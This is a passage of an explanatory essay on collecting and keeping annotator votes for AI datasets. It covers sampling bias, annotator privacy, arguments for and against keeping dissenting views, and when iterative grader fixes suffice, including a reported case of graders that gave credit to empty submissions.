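If the team only wants to know the average support across the dataset, it doesn't need twenty votes on any item. Two votes on each of 100 randomly chosen items would give a standard error of about 0.03 when support is 60%.

### Whose votes, and who can see them

The standard error measures only the random variation in who is sampled, not the bias from sampling an unrepresentative group. Suppose 60% of all doctors would approve an answer, but 75% of those at the team's own hospital would. Asking twenty colleagues would give an estimate near 75%, with a typical error of 18 percentage points including the bias. Asking ten doctors drawn at random from the whole profession would have a typical error of 15 points, at half the price.

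Teams often recruit annotators who are easy to reach. Ke and colleagues drew all their annotators from one vendor's pool of ten. Bayram found two unpaid volunteers through personal contacts. Both were native Turkish speakers with degrees, but neither had expertise in every subject they checked. Such people can catch unclear wording, but their votes aren't an estimate of what specialists would think.

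More detail about the annotators helps users judge the sample, but makes the annotators easier to identify. In a small panel, "female cardiologist, aged 60 to 65" may be enough to identify someone. Even without demographic details, linking all of one person's votes could reveal their politics or religion. The risk is greater when an employer can look up who kept objecting.

As a compromise, the team could publish the votes under annotator codes that change with every item, so that users can see each split but can't follow a person from item to item. This is enough for soft labels. Models of individual annotators need the linked votes, which the team could share with researchers under controlled access. Annotators should know about both arrangements before they start. Bayram's reviewers gave informal verbal consent to the release of anonymized records, and the project never went to an ethics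 board.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no significant link between how many labels a person had given and how well the algorithms predicted that person's labels. This suggests that annotators might be able to share less data without much loss of accuracy. But the study compared different people and didn't test what happens when the same person withholds labels.

### The case against keeping every view

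Xu and Jurgens, who favor perspectivism, note that recorded disagreement can reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of perspective. They add that the evidence for using demographic information in perspectivist models is mixed. People of the same age or ethnicity often disagree, and a model with few labels from a group may fall back on a stereotype of it. An "older women" output in a jury model could therefore misrepresent the people it is supposed to include.

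These are good reasons to record why people voted as they did, and to be careful about predicting the votes of people who weren't asked. They are weaker reasons to discard votes that people actually cast, because a team can merge votes later but can't recover them from a merged label.

Lowmanstone and colleagues instead suggest that dataset builders who want accurate models should concentrate on guidelines that increase agreement. This makes sense when annotators are applying a rule. When they are giving opinions, it could improve the score without improving the model, because people who all follow the same instruction are easy to predict. The study also didn't change anyone's guidelines, so it gives no direct evidence that doing so would help.

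The hardest objection to keeping dissent is that some views deserve no influence. A developer may reasonably ignore annotators who find racial insults harmless. Recording their votes doesn't oblige anyone to train on them, and the record shows how many people the developer overruled and on what grounds. But storing every judgment, collecting reasons and repeating items all cost money, which for many datasets would be better spent on finding errors.

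### When a plain loop is enough

A team can first ask whether anything besides another vote could show that a dissenter is wrong. If a program crashes, a total doesn't add up or a file won't open, the team should fix the problem and check again until it is gone. *EvoCowork* reports that its automatic graders gave full marks to all 240 reference solutions, but the graders for seven document tasks and 15 spreadsheet tasks also gave some credit to empty folders. These graders need repair and another run, and adding more reviewers would not help.

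The presentation graders passed such checks, giving empty and corrupt submissions zero every time, but their scores for real work differed from the human raters' by an average of 9.6 points out of 100, the largest gap of the four task types. The team can use a loop to confirm that a grader runs properly, but it needs independent human judgments to find out whether the grader's scores reflect a presentation's quality.

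A plain loop is the wrong tool for opinions and for questions on which fully informed experts would still give different advice. Many items involve both facts and judgments, and the team can treat them separately. It can revise the ibuprofen answer until the dose, the units and the patient's history are correct, then collect votes on whether to give a dose at all.

Even when a plain loop is appropriate, the team should save the first votes and the drafts they were cast on. This takes little effort, and if a supposedly checkable answer later turns out to be a matter of opinion, the team can see who had said so.
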